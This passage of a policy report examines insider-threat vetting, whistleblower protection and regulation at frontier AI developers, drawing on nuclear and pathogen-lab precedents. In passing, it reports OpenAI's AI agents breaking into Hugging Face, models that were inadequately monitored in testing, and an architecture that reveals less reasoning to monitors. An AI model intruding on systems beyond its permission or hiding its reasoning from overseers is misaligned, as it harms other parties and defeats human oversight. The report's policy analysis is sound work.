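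These steps come too late if the person has already copied what they want. In 2017, the self-driving car company Waymo alleged that Anthony Levandowski, an engineer, had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files about six weeks before he resigned. Uber later bought the company he founded. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one trade secret and received a presidential pardon the next year. When someone with sensitive access gives notice, a developer should therefore review at least the previous three months of their activity. It should also remove them from sensitive meetings immediately.

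None of this removes what the researcher remembers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not realize that certain knowledge belongs to the company. The researcher may regard it simply as experience.

#### What the law allows

California law makes it hard to keep that knowledge from competitors. The state voids almost all agreements that stop an employee from joining a rival, and since 2024 this has included agreements signed in other states. A company that puts such a clause in an employment contract breaks the law.

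Trade-secret law still applies after an employee leaves, and relying on memory instead of files is no defense. The law can also protect negative results, such as a list of expensive experiments that failed. But the company has to show that the information was secret, that it made reasonable efforts to protect it, and that the former employee used or disclosed it, or threatened to. Former employees may still use their general skill and experience. In machine learning, it can be very hard to distinguish a secret technique from good judgment about what to try next.

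California courts also reject the argument that a person should be kept out of a new job because they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets there. Federal law forbids judges from restricting someone's employment merely because of what that person knows. Courts can restrict a person's work when there is evidence of wrongdoing. In the Waymo case, a judge ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from its work on lidar, the laser sensors at the center of the dispute.

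British law lets companies restrict departing staff more than California law does. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some staff in Britain to non-compete agreements of up to a year, while continuing to pay them. A year is long enough for many AI techniques to lose their value. A California developer can offer an employee a long paid notice period, but it can't stop them from resigning early and joining a rival.

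With so little legal protection, a California developer has to rely mainly on compartments that it sets up before anyone resigns.

### The nuclear industry's shared record

Nuclear workers also move between plants, and the plants share information about them through the Personnel Access Data System, which is controlled by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. The institute's guide to screening, *NEI 03-01 (Revision 4)* (2014), is organized around this exchange.

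Plants continue to exchange information after letting the welder in. If one plant discovers new, damaging information about the welder, it must share it that same day with the reviewing official at every other plant where the welder has access.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About Access Authorization*, a worker refused access at one plant may still apply elsewhere, and the plant that refused access must keep its record for five years. The worker can request the information behind the refusal, although the plant may remove the names of its sources. Plants can set stricter standards than the NRC requires, so one plant may refuse a worker whom another would have accepted. The NRC doesn't routinely review individual refusals.

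Control of the database can cause conflict. In 2018, the Nuclear Energy Institute cut off access for the utility Florida Power & Light, whose parent company had decided to leave the institute. The utility sued, according to Courthouse News, saying it could not efficiently screen the additional workers for a reactor maintenance shutdown due to begin five days later. A judge ruled that the agreement limited the database to current members, according to *Nuclear Trade Group Gets Quick Win In Database Access Suit*, a news report reposted on a forum for nuclear workers. If large AI developers controlled a similar record, they could pressure a smaller competitor by cutting off its access.

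### Could AI developers share one?

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues surveyed ranked the exchange of threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons second in importance among all the projects they considered. A developer can warn others that spies are approaching researchers at a certain conference without naming any employee. A record of refusals, however, would have to name people, and American law makes that much harder.

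The Fair Credit Reporting Act would probably cover a shared database, even one run by a nonprofit. The act exempts a company that reports only its own experience with someone, so one developer could answer another's questions directly. An organization that collected such reports from every developer would not be exempt. It would have to follow reasonable procedures to make its records as accurate as possible and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days.

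Defamation law would discourage companies from contributing to a shared record, because a developer that wrongly listed someone as a thief could be sued. California protects employers who answer a reference request honestly and without malice, but that protection fits a phone call better than an entry open to the whole industry. Automatic alerts would also be risky because the state's law against blacklisting treats volunteering the reason someone left as initial evidence of a violation. An employer may truthfully give the reason if another employer specifically asks.

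Antitrust law raises the most serious objection. A federal regulation requires nuclear plants to refuse people whom other plants have refused. AI developers compete for the same researchers, and a private agreement to refuse anyone another developer had refused could amount to an illegal boycott. In 2010, the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other companies over agreements not to recruit each other's staff. Four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle claims by employees. Developers would be at less legal risk if they shared records and each made its own decision, but they would still have to show that the sharing served security and did not hold down pay or keep people from changing jobs.

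Such a record can be misused. In 2009, Britain's data-protection regulator found that more than 40 construction companies had been using a secret file on 3,213 people. Some entries recorded union activity or complaints about safety. Workers could spend years without a job and never learn why. Frontier AI has far fewer employers than construction, so a wrongly listed researcher would have even fewer other employers to apply to.

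Congress could authorize a shared record and require an independent operator, notice to the researcher and a right of appeal. Even with these safeguards, the record should contain only serious, proven findings, such as a conviction for stealing trade secrets or the use of a false identity. A company should not share a refusal based on an official's unease.

Developers could begin with the part of the nuclear system that lets one plant rely on another's completed checks. A researcher could ask a trusted outside firm to verify their identity, degrees and past jobs once, and then choose which employers may see the results. A new employer would still decide whether to trust the researcher and would have to ask about anything that had changed since the verification, but it could skip much of the three-week check. A researcher who had never used the service would not look suspicious.

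## Would researchers accept vetting?

A researcher who dislikes a developer's vetting questions can usually find an employer that doesn't ask them, so even well-designed checks could drive away the people a company most wants to keep. Nobody appears to have surveyed frontier AI staff about nuclear-style vetting. The closest evidence comes from American biologists, who in 2009 faced a proposal to extend the weapons programs' personnel checks to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

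### The anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Twenty-two people became infected and five died. Until then, the federal government had regulated mainly the shipping of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins it considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. New laws required every laboratory that possessed these agents to register, and everyone with access to them to pass a security risk assessment.

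The assessment is a records check. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a laboratory's responsible official requests access for a scientist, who completes a form and two fingerprint cards for an FBI unit to review. The FBI checks whether the scientist falls into a barred category, such as people with a felony conviction, a dishonorable military discharge or a past commitment to a mental institution. A nuclear plant's reviewing official has no list of barred categories and must weigh the whole file.

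The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had acted alone in sending the letters, and the Justice Department closed the case in February 2010. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from.

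A panel made up mostly of psychiatrists then read Ivins's medical records and concluded in 2011 that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance, and that the Army could have learned of it. If the FBI was right about him, this is probably the best single case for deeper vetting of scientists. But the warning signs were in old medical records, which a private employer has little right to see.

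### Why the biologists' board said no

Before the FBI closed the case, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on the misuse of biology, how to ensure that people with access to select agents were reliable. One option was a national personnel reliability program, which could have meant psychological tests, drug tests, credit checks and polygraphs for thousands of university scientists. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against a national program but left laboratories free to create their own.

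The board argued mainly from a lack of evidence. It listed the traits it wanted in a scientist with access, including emotional stability and resistance to coercion, but found that some were very hard to measure and that little evidence linked the usual tests to catching insiders. It called credit checks, for example, "essentially meaningless" as a measure of vulnerability. They would cover graduate students and tenured professors alike, and nobody could say how much debt made either of them dangerous.

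The board also thought a national program could make the country less safe. It expected many talented young scientists to choose subjects with fewer rules, which would leave fewer people working on vaccines and treatments for the diseases a terrorist might spread. Isolating select-agent researchers from other scientists might even make an insider attack more likely.

These were predictions, and the board had no count of scientists who had left over security rules. NSABB judged the insider risk to be "quite small," but it disclosed in a footnote that nobody had briefed it on what the anthrax investigation, the most relevant case, had found about personnel reliability. Most of its voting members were scientists or physicians, whose colleagues would have borne the burden.

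The board preferred to rely on people inside the laboratory. It wanted laboratory heads to know their staff well enough to notice changes, and institutions to protect both the person who reports a colleague and the colleague. It also suggested letting scientists step back from select-agent work during an illness or a stressful time at home, without penalty. An AI developer could easily copy this. For example, an engineer going through a divorce could give up the power to approve copies of model weights for a month and get it back on request.

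Few people at the board's public meeting supported the two-person rule. Laboratories that had tried it said it used a lot of resources, and small ones struggled to find a second person. This objection is weaker at an AI developer, because the second person can approve a file transfer remotely.

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) noted that people accused or convicted in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening, so it also considered how laboratories could monitor and manage people after granting them access.

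### What happened after 2012

A 2010 executive order (reproduced by CustomsMobile) directed agencies to place the select agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse in a separate group, Tier 1, and to consider shortening the overall list. It also warned that the way the government regulated work with these agents could discourage legitimate research.

The resulting rule, published in October 2012, requires institutions to assess people's suitability before and throughout their access to Tier 1 agents, which include the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. According to *Trimming tiers*, staff must report changes in themselves or their colleagues that might affect their ability to work with these agents. Institutions largely choose how to assess people, so one university can run credit checks while another relies on interviews.

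Few people fail the federal records check. The Federal Select Agent Program had 8,599 active security risk assessments in 2023 and denied access to 17 people. It reported 18 denials for 2024 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). An approval lasts up to three years, so if about a third of the 8,599 came up for review in 2023, roughly 0.6 percent of those people failed the FBI's check. That fits the rate of under 1 percent that NSABB reported in 2009.

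NSABB took the low rate as a sign that institutions were already screening out unsuitable people or that the check was deterring them. But the rate would be just as low if few people with doctorates had records that a search of criminal databases would flag. The figures also leave out anyone an institution turned away after its own suitability assessment, so they are weak evidence of what the 2012 rule achieved.

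There is better evidence on how the earlier laws affected research. In 2010, Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002 with those on a bacterium the rules did not cover. The number of authors and papers grew, so the feared exodus did not show up overall. But authors entered and left the field faster than in the comparison field, and researchers published between a fifth and a half as many papers per million dollars of federal research money as before.

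The laws may not have caused all of that fall in efficiency, because funding rose steeply after the anthrax letters and some of it paid for new people and equipment that would take years to produce results. The study also came out before the 2012 rule, so it cannot show any further effect of suitability assessments. It suggests that funding can keep a heavily regulated field growing even as the work becomes slower and more expensive.

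### How similar are AI developers?

Pathogen laboratories share some problems with AI developers. A scientist can grow large quantities of bacteria from a tiny sample, so counting vials, like counting files, is a poor way to detect theft. The AI field also grew out of universities, where researchers discuss their work openly. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of this openness to attract staff and encourage new ideas, according to the Reuters investigation carried by NDTV.

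One of NSABB's arguments is that most select agents occur in nature. Someone who can't steal the anthrax bacterium from a laboratory, for example, might find it in soil. This argument applies less well to AI, because a frontier model's weights can't be found in nature. Algorithmic insights are closer to pathogens in this respect, since a competitor may discover the same technique independently.

A young biologist who avoids vetting by switching to an unregulated microbe may give up very little, but an AI researcher who leaves frontier work to avoid it may lose a large salary, valuable shares and access to computing power that few universities can match. The easiest way for the researcher to avoid vetting is to join a competitor that doesn't require it, so the only developer to require vetting could lose people even if few would leave the field altogether.

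AI staff have also accepted some secrecy already. They sign confidentiality agreements when they join and often can't publish their best results. Virtually all select-agent research, by contrast, is unclassified, and much of it takes place at universities. Being told not to publish is a bigger change for a professor than for an OpenAI employee.

AI developers also have many more people. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, and 1,385 others signed a petition calling for slower AI development. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes her guess that the signers made up 8 to 10 percent of all frontier AI staff. If so, these companies employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people, up to twice the number with access to select agents in the whole country. Vetting them all would be a huge undertaking.

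### What AI staff have asked for

Some AI researchers have complained that their employer's security is too weak. According to NDTV, OpenAI employees began raising concerns with its leaders and board before it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three people familiar with the company's practices said that employees often modified the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models, and that the changes weren't always checked for security problems.

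In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that warned China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members after a hacker took details of GPT-4. OpenAI fired him in 2024 over an alleged leak, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says it was unclear what he was supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner later said the memo had contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it.

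Staff have also asked for closer monitoring of the models themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

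These people mostly wanted the company to restrict access to code, check its tools and watch its models, not necessarily to examine their own finances. Coxon, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who supports mandatory background checks, is an exception. A handful of people who spoke to reporters or wrote memos can't represent thousands of others, but their complaints contradict the idea that AI researchers oppose security in general.

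A developer could learn more from an anonymous survey of its own staff that asks about specific measures. Someone who would welcome a two-person rule might refuse a psychological interview, and a single question about "vetting" would miss that difference. Weapons scientists similarly objected to polygraphs while working under many other security rules.

The security experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed on the need for strict measures and on their drawbacks. They disagreed mainly about whether the need justified the drawbacks, which depends largely on how valuable a company's secrets are. A researcher who thinks a training recipe will be public in three months has little reason to tolerate a year of restrictions to protect it.

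The first two levels of protection impose little burden. RAND compares the third level, where personnel screening begins, to what security-conscious defense contractors already do, so many engineers evidently accept such conditions. But this comparison can't show whether the engineers an AI developer most wants would accept the same conditions.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Employees who accept vetting also have to trust the company not to use it against critics. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, after a leak inquiry. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI that September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

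The inquiry followed a September 1 article in The Information claiming that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. A model's internal design, or architecture, is one of a developer's most valuable secrets. It can also affect safety, because researchers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning. Balesni had been urging companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning.

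*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security team then asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The team looked at their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, some of which had disappearing messages turned on. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

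The two sides disagree about almost everything else. The table draws on Hindustan Times, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and OpenAI's statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. METR is a nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
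|---|---|---|
| Reason for firing them | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once; their safety concerns played no part | The stated reasons were a pretext to punish them for speaking out or working with outsiders |
| Outside contacts | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | They never shared confidential information; talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
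| Signal | The company had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
| An executive's email | Wang's access was not itself the problem | Wang had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| Explanation | The company generally keeps individual employment matters private | They received no written explanation of what they had mishandled |

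Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three fired researchers say they were not its source either. They wrote in their open letter that their contacts with outsiders took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also wrote that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

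Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for keeping personnel matters private, but that doesn't explain why the researchers themselves would receive nothing in writing. Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI can't read what the researchers sent, and the researchers can't use the messages to show that they shared nothing secret.

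OpenAI could have avoided some of this. If it had reviewed access to the executive's inbox every month, as nuclear plants do for their vital areas, Wang would have lost access long before she opened the email. An approved channel for talking to METR and Greenblatt would have left a record that could support or refute the accusation.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. OpenAI says it encourages debate and has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, its other employees can't see the evidence and may reasonably wonder what they are allowed to say. thezvi, a critic of OpenAI, expects the firings to discourage people from speaking regardless of who was right.

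On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to Constantin. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a similar accusation against xAI, in a lawsuit by a former engineer who claims he lost his job after repeatedly warning about risks from its chatbot, Grok.

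### How a safety critic can look like an insider threat

A vetting program could unintentionally make this conflict worse. Insider-threat training commonly treats anger at an employer as a warning sign, and people who report hazards are often angry. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". An analyst using a standard checklist might flag that remark, along with frequent messages to an outside organization and an interest in projects beyond his own team, even though all three could also be signs of a conscientious safety researcher.

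Questions about outside contacts cause a similar problem. A developer has good reason to ask whether an employee is talking to a foreign official or a competitor, but the answers could also reveal who has been talking to a regulator or a journalist. California generally bars employers from asking to see employees' personal messages unless they reasonably believe the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation. A leak inquiry can fall within this exception, so the law offers whistleblowers limited protection in a situation where they may need it most.

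The developer should therefore tell staff in advance what they may share and with whom. Anthropic has made a start by agreeing to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and telling employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, including model architectures. That exception matters because architecture was at the center of the dispute at OpenAI, but employees at least know what they may not share.

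### What protects a nuclear worker who reports a hazard?

Nuclear workers have legal protection that most AI researchers lack. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act bars nuclear employers from punishing a worker for reporting a suspected safety violation, refusing to take part in one or testifying about it. The worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker with back pay. If the department hasn't issued a final decision within a year, the worker can take the case to federal court.

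The worker must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the worker anyway. If such a law had covered the OpenAI researchers and they had shown that protected reports contributed to their dismissal, the company would have had to show its evidence to someone outside the company.

Under section 50.7 of Title 10, the NRC can fine a licensee or revoke its license for retaliating against a worker who reports a safety concern. The rule also bars agreements that stop workers from taking such concerns to the agency. An employer may still discipline or dismiss someone who has reported a problem, if it does so for a legitimate, unrelated reason.

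The two can be hard to separate. In 1984, Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained that coworkers were not cleaning up uranium contamination. When nothing changed, she deliberately left a contaminated table uncleaned and marked the spill with red tape to show her supervisors. The company fired her for failing to clean it. An administrative judge ruled in her favor, but the Secretary of Labor dismissed the case because she had missed the deadline, then 30 days. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that she could still sue under state law.

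The NRC can also act before anyone loses their job. In 2016, it sent the Tennessee Valley Authority a "chilling effect letter" after finding that some operations staff at the Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns. The letter required the company to explain how it would correct this. No agency has a similar role at AI developers, so if OpenAI's staff are afraid to raise concerns, they have to rely largely on the company, Congress and the press to look into it.

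### What AI law protects

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowing by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. As under the nuclear statute, once an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove that it had independent reasons.

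Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, send them monthly updates on any investigation, and brief directors and officers every quarter.

All three OpenAI researchers might have qualified as covered employees under SB 53, but the law protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. METR and Greenblatt are outside the company and are not government authorities. An employee who tells them about a danger may have no protection under the law, even if METR and Greenblatt understand the danger better than any official would.

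The law is more useful to someone who reports weak security. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased model weights, and they break the law if they don't follow their published framework. An engineer who is not a covered employee could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or a supervisor.

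Federal trade-secret law adds some protection by letting people confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. A bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025 would also protect employees who report security lapses that could let foreigners acquire advanced AI. It would cover warnings like Aschenbrenner's, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

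In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026. The law protects workers who report internally or to the authorities, and those who go public when the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. These protections are broader than SB 53's, which do not cover going to the press.

A developer can do more than these laws require. It could name the outside safety groups its staff may contact and promise not to treat such contact as a warning sign in itself. If a security inquiry involved someone who had recently raised a safety concern, a reviewer outside the chain of command they had criticized could examine the evidence before the company took permanent action. If the security team thought a theft was under way, it could still suspend the person's access to weights immediately, and the company would keep paying them.

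## Who would set the rules and check that they are followed?

An AI developer that promises its staff a fair security inquiry can usually break that promise legally. But if a nuclear plant's managers stop screening workers properly, a federal agency can fine the company or order the reactor to shut down.

### What makes the nuclear rules binding

Running a commercial reactor in the United States requires a license from the NRC, which can suspend or revoke it. Each licensee must include its access authorization program in a security plan that the agency approves, and needs permission for any change that would weaken the plan. Inspectors check that the plant follows the plan. Section 73.56 also lists who needs authorization, so a company can't shrink the program by changing job titles.

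The NRC can fine a licensee more than $300,000 a day for each violation, but most violations bring no fine. According to the NRC, inspectors usually record minor violations in a report, along with what the plant is doing about them. The agency considers a fine when a violation had actual consequences, and it has a separate process for violations that were willful or could hinder its oversight. According to comments on this policy released by the NRC, the agency treats a willful violation very differently from a problem that a plant identifies on its own in good faith, so managers have a reason to look for their own mistakes.

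The NRC has enforced the access rule even when nothing happened to the reactor. At the Dresden plant in Illinois, a senior reactor operator planned to rob an armored car and tried to recruit a colleague. Police arrested him in May 2012 over an armed carjacking. In 2013, the NRC proposed a $70,000 fine against the plant's owner, Exelon, because coworkers who knew of his plans had not made the report that behavioral observation requires.

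The fine was tiny for a company with annual revenue above $20 billion. It probably mattered more that an outside agency had investigated, described the failure publicly and could return to check that the plant had fixed it. At an AI developer, coworkers who kept quiet about a similar plan would break a company policy at most, and no agency would inspect the company's reporting program.

### What binds AI developers

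No AI developer needs a license to train a model. Several laws and codes mention insiders, but none goes as far as section 73.56:

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires on insiders | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Background checks, training and integrity tests, or equivalent measures | Fines under the EU's AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published account of how they protect unreleased weights | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
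| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Nearly the same as California | Fines, from January 1, 2027 |
| Section 1513 of the US defense authorization act | Companies that develop, store or host AI for the Defense Department | Whatever security rules the department writes into its contracts | Loss of contracts |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the most specific about staff. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain read or write access to unreleased model parameters" (the weights). The checks also cover people with access to the systems that control who can reach the weights, including administrators who could give a thief access.

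The Code doesn't say what a background check must include, what should disqualify someone, or whether that person can appeal, so a phone call to a former employer might be enough to comply. European data-protection law also restricts the use of criminal records, so a check in Paris may reveal less than one in San Francisco.

The Code also calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" without defining it. In human resources, an integrity test is often a questionnaire about honesty, but in policing it can mean a staged temptation, such as an undercover officer offering a bribe. Researchers would probably react very differently to the two.

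Signatories to the Code must review who may access the weights at least every six months, compared with every 31 days for a nuclear plant's vital areas. They also choose which attackers to defend against, and must include insiders, though not necessarily those recruited by a foreign state. They may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same goal if they justify the change to the EU's AI Office. The Code has no comparable protections for training recipes and other algorithmic insights.

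Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which remains voluntary (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to have adequate cybersecurity, and following the Code is one way to show that they do. The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026, but models that were on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

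The European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. CSET, the Georgetown research group, judged that the safety and security chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The chapter has only a few lines on staff, so if CSET's judgment applies to those lines too, companies were doing very little in that area.

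California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that addresses threats from "internal or external parties". New York's law has substantially the same text. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither law sets a minimum standard. A developer could therefore comply without including background checks in its plan or carrying any out.

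European and Californian rules also treat theft differently. The European Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights. California's SB 53 counts unauthorized access to weights as a reportable critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. An engineer could therefore take a model to another country, and California officials might not learn of it until someone used the model to hurt people.

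The federal provision began as Section 1627 of a draft defense bill. GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it as procurement requirements meant to address insider threats and supply chain risks. Congress enacted it in December 2025 as Section 1513. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Defense Department to write a security framework, but the clause on insiders concerns "the workforce of the Department of Defense" and doesn't mention the staff of the companies that build the models.

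Section 1513 could still apply to those companies. Its framework must also cover the theft of AI systems, and the contract rules apply to the weights and development methods of any model the department acquires. The section is therefore broader than the European Code, which protects only the weights. The strictest rules must protect AI systems about as well as the government's own national security systems are protected. The department also has to weigh the benefits of these rules against how much they would slow AI development.

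According to Mondaq, the requirements will become part of the Defense Department's procurement regulations and its cybersecurity certification program for contractors. The law required a status update to Congress by mid-June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework. The requirements will not apply to developers that sell nothing to the department.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a developer that disregarded it would not be breaking the law.

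### What the developers promise

Since the American laws mostly hold developers to their own published plans, the wording of those plans matters.

Anthropic is the most open about its limits. ASL-3, its security standard for models that could help cause a catastrophe, does not cover defense against "sophisticated insiders". In a February 2026 report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, the company said that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." Delaney and colleagues take this group to include people who work with foreign intelligence services. Anthropic therefore promises some protection against an employee who steals alone, but not against an engineer recruited and trained by a government.

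OpenAI makes a broader promise with less detail. Its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that can withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", which could include a foreign agent employed there. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds that the framework describes vaguely, or not at all, which extra measures would protect dangerous models that OpenAI uses only internally. The extra measures also apply only to models that have reached OpenAI's highest danger level or that OpenAI expects will reach it. OpenAI might never test some internal models for that level, such as a version with its safety restrictions removed for research, which an insider would have good reason to steal.

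In 2025, Nevo criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop insiders. Google DeepMind has since revised its framework, but the passage Delaney and colleagues cite from the new version concerns AI models undermining human control rather than disloyal staff. In its 2025 framework, xAI claimed its security was sufficient to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state.

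No company in this group clearly promises to stop a government-backed insider. Anthropic's admission is more useful than OpenAI's general wording because it shows a regulator or customer what is missing.

### What confidential reports could add

Publishing every detail of a company's insider defenses would help the people those defenses are meant to stop. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues propose that developers send these details to regulators in a confidential annex to their ordinary risk reports.

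The annex would describe how the company vets people for high-risk jobs and state how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, including access to models without safety filters. It would list security violations, whether or not anyone meant harm, and give the number of people the company had flagged as a concern. It would also cover tests in which someone plays an insider who has help from a foreign intelligence service.

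The number of people with access may be the most valuable part of a developer's report, because it is easy to compare across developers and an inspector can check it against the company's systems. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) would let at most 20 people copy the model weights. If one developer reported 30 and another 3,000, a regulator would know which to inspect first without looking at anyone's personal file.

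The number of people flagged is harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues would count a low number as evidence of safety if the company also vets staff thoroughly and deters wrongdoing, but a company that is bad at noticing trouble would report a low number too. Nevo proposes a test that could help distinguish the two cases: quarterly exercises in which government teams attack important AI systems, sometimes using an employee's credentials. If a company had flagged nobody all year and also failed to notice a team using an employee's credentials, its low number would be weak evidence of safety.

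European regulators already receive some of this information. Developers that sign the Code must describe all their security measures to the AI Office without redactions, unless a national security law requires redactions. Delaney and colleagues want counts of the people at each level of access, which the Code doesn't explicitly require.

Keeping the reports secret would prevent employees and the public from checking whether they were honest, although staff can contact the AI Office through its confidential whistleblower tool. A regulator that collected the reports would also hold a record of every developer's weaknesses, which foreign spies would want. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the reports are useful only if the regulator has people who can assess them.

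### Companies, a regulator or the security services?

Developers could regulate themselves and hire outside auditors without any new law. The nuclear industry has done something similar since 1979, when utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects each plant and gives it a confidential rating, which affects the price of the plant's insurance.

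The institute has had a regulator behind it, though. In 1987, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. The institute had criticized the plant's management for years, but the utility replaced its top executives only after the shutdown.

AI developers have less reason than utilities to police one another. A reactor accident at one company could close every plant in the country, while a theft from OpenAI would not stop Google from training models. Nevo also argues that a developer puts itself at a disadvantage if it alone spends heavily on security.

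A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. After the accounting scandal at Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but no similar body inspects AI auditors. Gekker and colleagues, some of whom sell AI security audits, suggest that in partnerships between government and industry, a joint board could oversee independent audits.

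A licensing regulator would have the most power over a company, because it could forbid training or release until the company fixed a problem. Congress would have to create the regulator and define which activities need a license. This definition is easier to write for nuclear power, where a reactor is a building in a known place, than for AI. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance, so a threshold that covers every dangerous model today could miss an equally capable one in two years.

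Regulators can also be slow. Soon after the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered nuclear plants to tighten access, but plants had until March 2010 to comply with the permanent rule. An AI regulator would need a similar power to issue orders quickly. Those orders should expire after a few months unless the regulator has published its reasons, so that a temporary measure doesn't become permanent without debate.

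Government clearances would use intelligence records that neither an auditor nor a regulator could search. But they would also let officials decide who may work on AI, and officials have used clearances politically before. In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, after he opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy voided the decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed.

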